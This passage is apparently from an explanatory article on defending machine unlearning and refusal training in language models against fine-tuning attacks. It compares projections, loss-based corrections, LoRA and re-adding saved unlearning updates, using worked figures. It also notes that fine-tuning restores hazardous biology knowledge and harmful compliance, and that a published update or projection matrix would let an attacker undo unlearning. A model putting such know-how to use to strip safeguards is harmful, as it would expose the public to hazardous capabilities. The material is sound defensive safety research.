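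A fixed projection fails if the sensitive directions move. In the curved valley, holding y at 0 while x moves to −t does damage of ½λk²t⁴, so the fourth power comes back even though the path is perfectly straight. If the developer recomputes the directions at intervals of τ, the damage is only about

$$\tfrac12\lambda k^2t^2\tau^2.$$

Computing them five times during the run instead of once cuts the damage by a factor of about 25. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes SafeAnchor, a method that updates a Fisher-based safety subspace as a model learns one field after another and retrains the model on safety examples when its safety declines. An unlearning version would have to keep the forget-set text and recompute the matrix on it during customers' fine-tuning runs, which would add to the cost of each run.

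### Limiting the total change

The developer can instead limit where training may end up. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, propose keeping the later update d inside the ellipsoid

$$\tfrac12d^{\top}\mathcal I d\le\varepsilon,$$

where ε is now the damage the developer will tolerate. With λ = 100 and ε = 0.5, the small example allows y to move by at most 0.1. Because the limit applies to the whole change, a curved path has to stop at the edge no matter how it got there. The ellipsoid is only as accurate as the quadratic approximation behind it, though.

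*SPARD* (2026) avoids this by checking the safety loss itself. It does nothing while the loss is below a threshold, and otherwise takes the smallest step that should bring it back. With the forget loss F and a threshold b, the correction would be

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{F(\theta)-b}{\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2}\,\nabla F.$$

If F is 0.5, the threshold is 0.3 and the gradient has length 2, the correction moves the weights by 0.1. The method needs no assumption about angles, but it protects only knowledge that the developer's forget-set examples cover.

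Cruder limits don't work as well. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that a model trained on harmful examples under a strict limit on how far its activations could move regained its harmful capabilities with less movement than ordinary harmless training causes. Restricting updates to LoRA helps at first. After training on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues' standard Llama model complied with 2.4% of harmful requests when they used LoRA, compared with 75.4% when they used full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure rose to 44.8%.

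### Reapplying the unlearning update

The easiest approach is to let training undo the unlearning and then restore the unlearning afterwards. McKinney and colleagues tested this for K-FADE, their Gauss-Newton method, along with RMU and ELM, a method that steers a model towards harmless, coherent text on the forgotten subject. None of the three withstood the fine-tuning attacks, which in some runs used a small part of the forget set.

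The researchers then added each saved update u to the fine-tuned weights. This lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions again, even for models that had trained directly on forget-set text, and K-FADE's update worked much better than the others. The repair takes one addition per weight and no further training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss on harmful content, so an old update may still point in the right direction, which could explain why the repair works. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 11-fold change in sensitivity that Guo and colleagues measured, unless the change mainly affects how steep the loss is rather than which directions matter.

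Adding all of u again may be too much. If later training has undone a fraction φ of the update, the repaired model contains (2 − φ)u. With φ = 0.4, this is 1.6u, or 60% more than the developer originally chose. Adding φu would restore the original amount, but that might not be enough if the knowledge returned by a route that u doesn't block.

McKinney and colleagues measured the biology answers but not the repair's effect on newly learned skills. A similar safety method, RESTA, adds a stored "safety vector" after fine-tuning, and *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) warns that changing all the weights this way can harm the new task. A company that fine-tunes models for customers would therefore have to test both the biology answers and the new skills before handing over access. It could also retrain the model briefly. Guo and colleagues fully restored refusals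 with 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 safety examples after fine-tuning on 5,000.

### Why these replies fail for public weights

All of these methods require control over the training process or the resulting model. *SLDR* (2026) notes that defences applied during fine-tuning generally require changes to the user's training pipeline. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs their own pipeline, and can skip the projection, ignore the limit and not add u back. McKinney and colleagues therefore say that K-FADE is not an effective defence for open-weight models.

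A developer could publish the tools for honest users, who may not want the knowledge to return. But the same files would help an attacker. Subtracting a published u from the unlearned weights gives back the original model exactly, with no training at all, and a published projection matrix tells an attacker which directions the developer is trying to protect. (If the original weights are already public, as they are for Zephyr-7B, an attacker doesn't need either.)

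For public weights, the developer has to deal with curvature before release. Training against simulated fine-tuning partly does this, because it measures the forget loss after several fine-tuning steps. It therefore accounts for any turn the fine-tuning path takes during those steps, but not for later turns.
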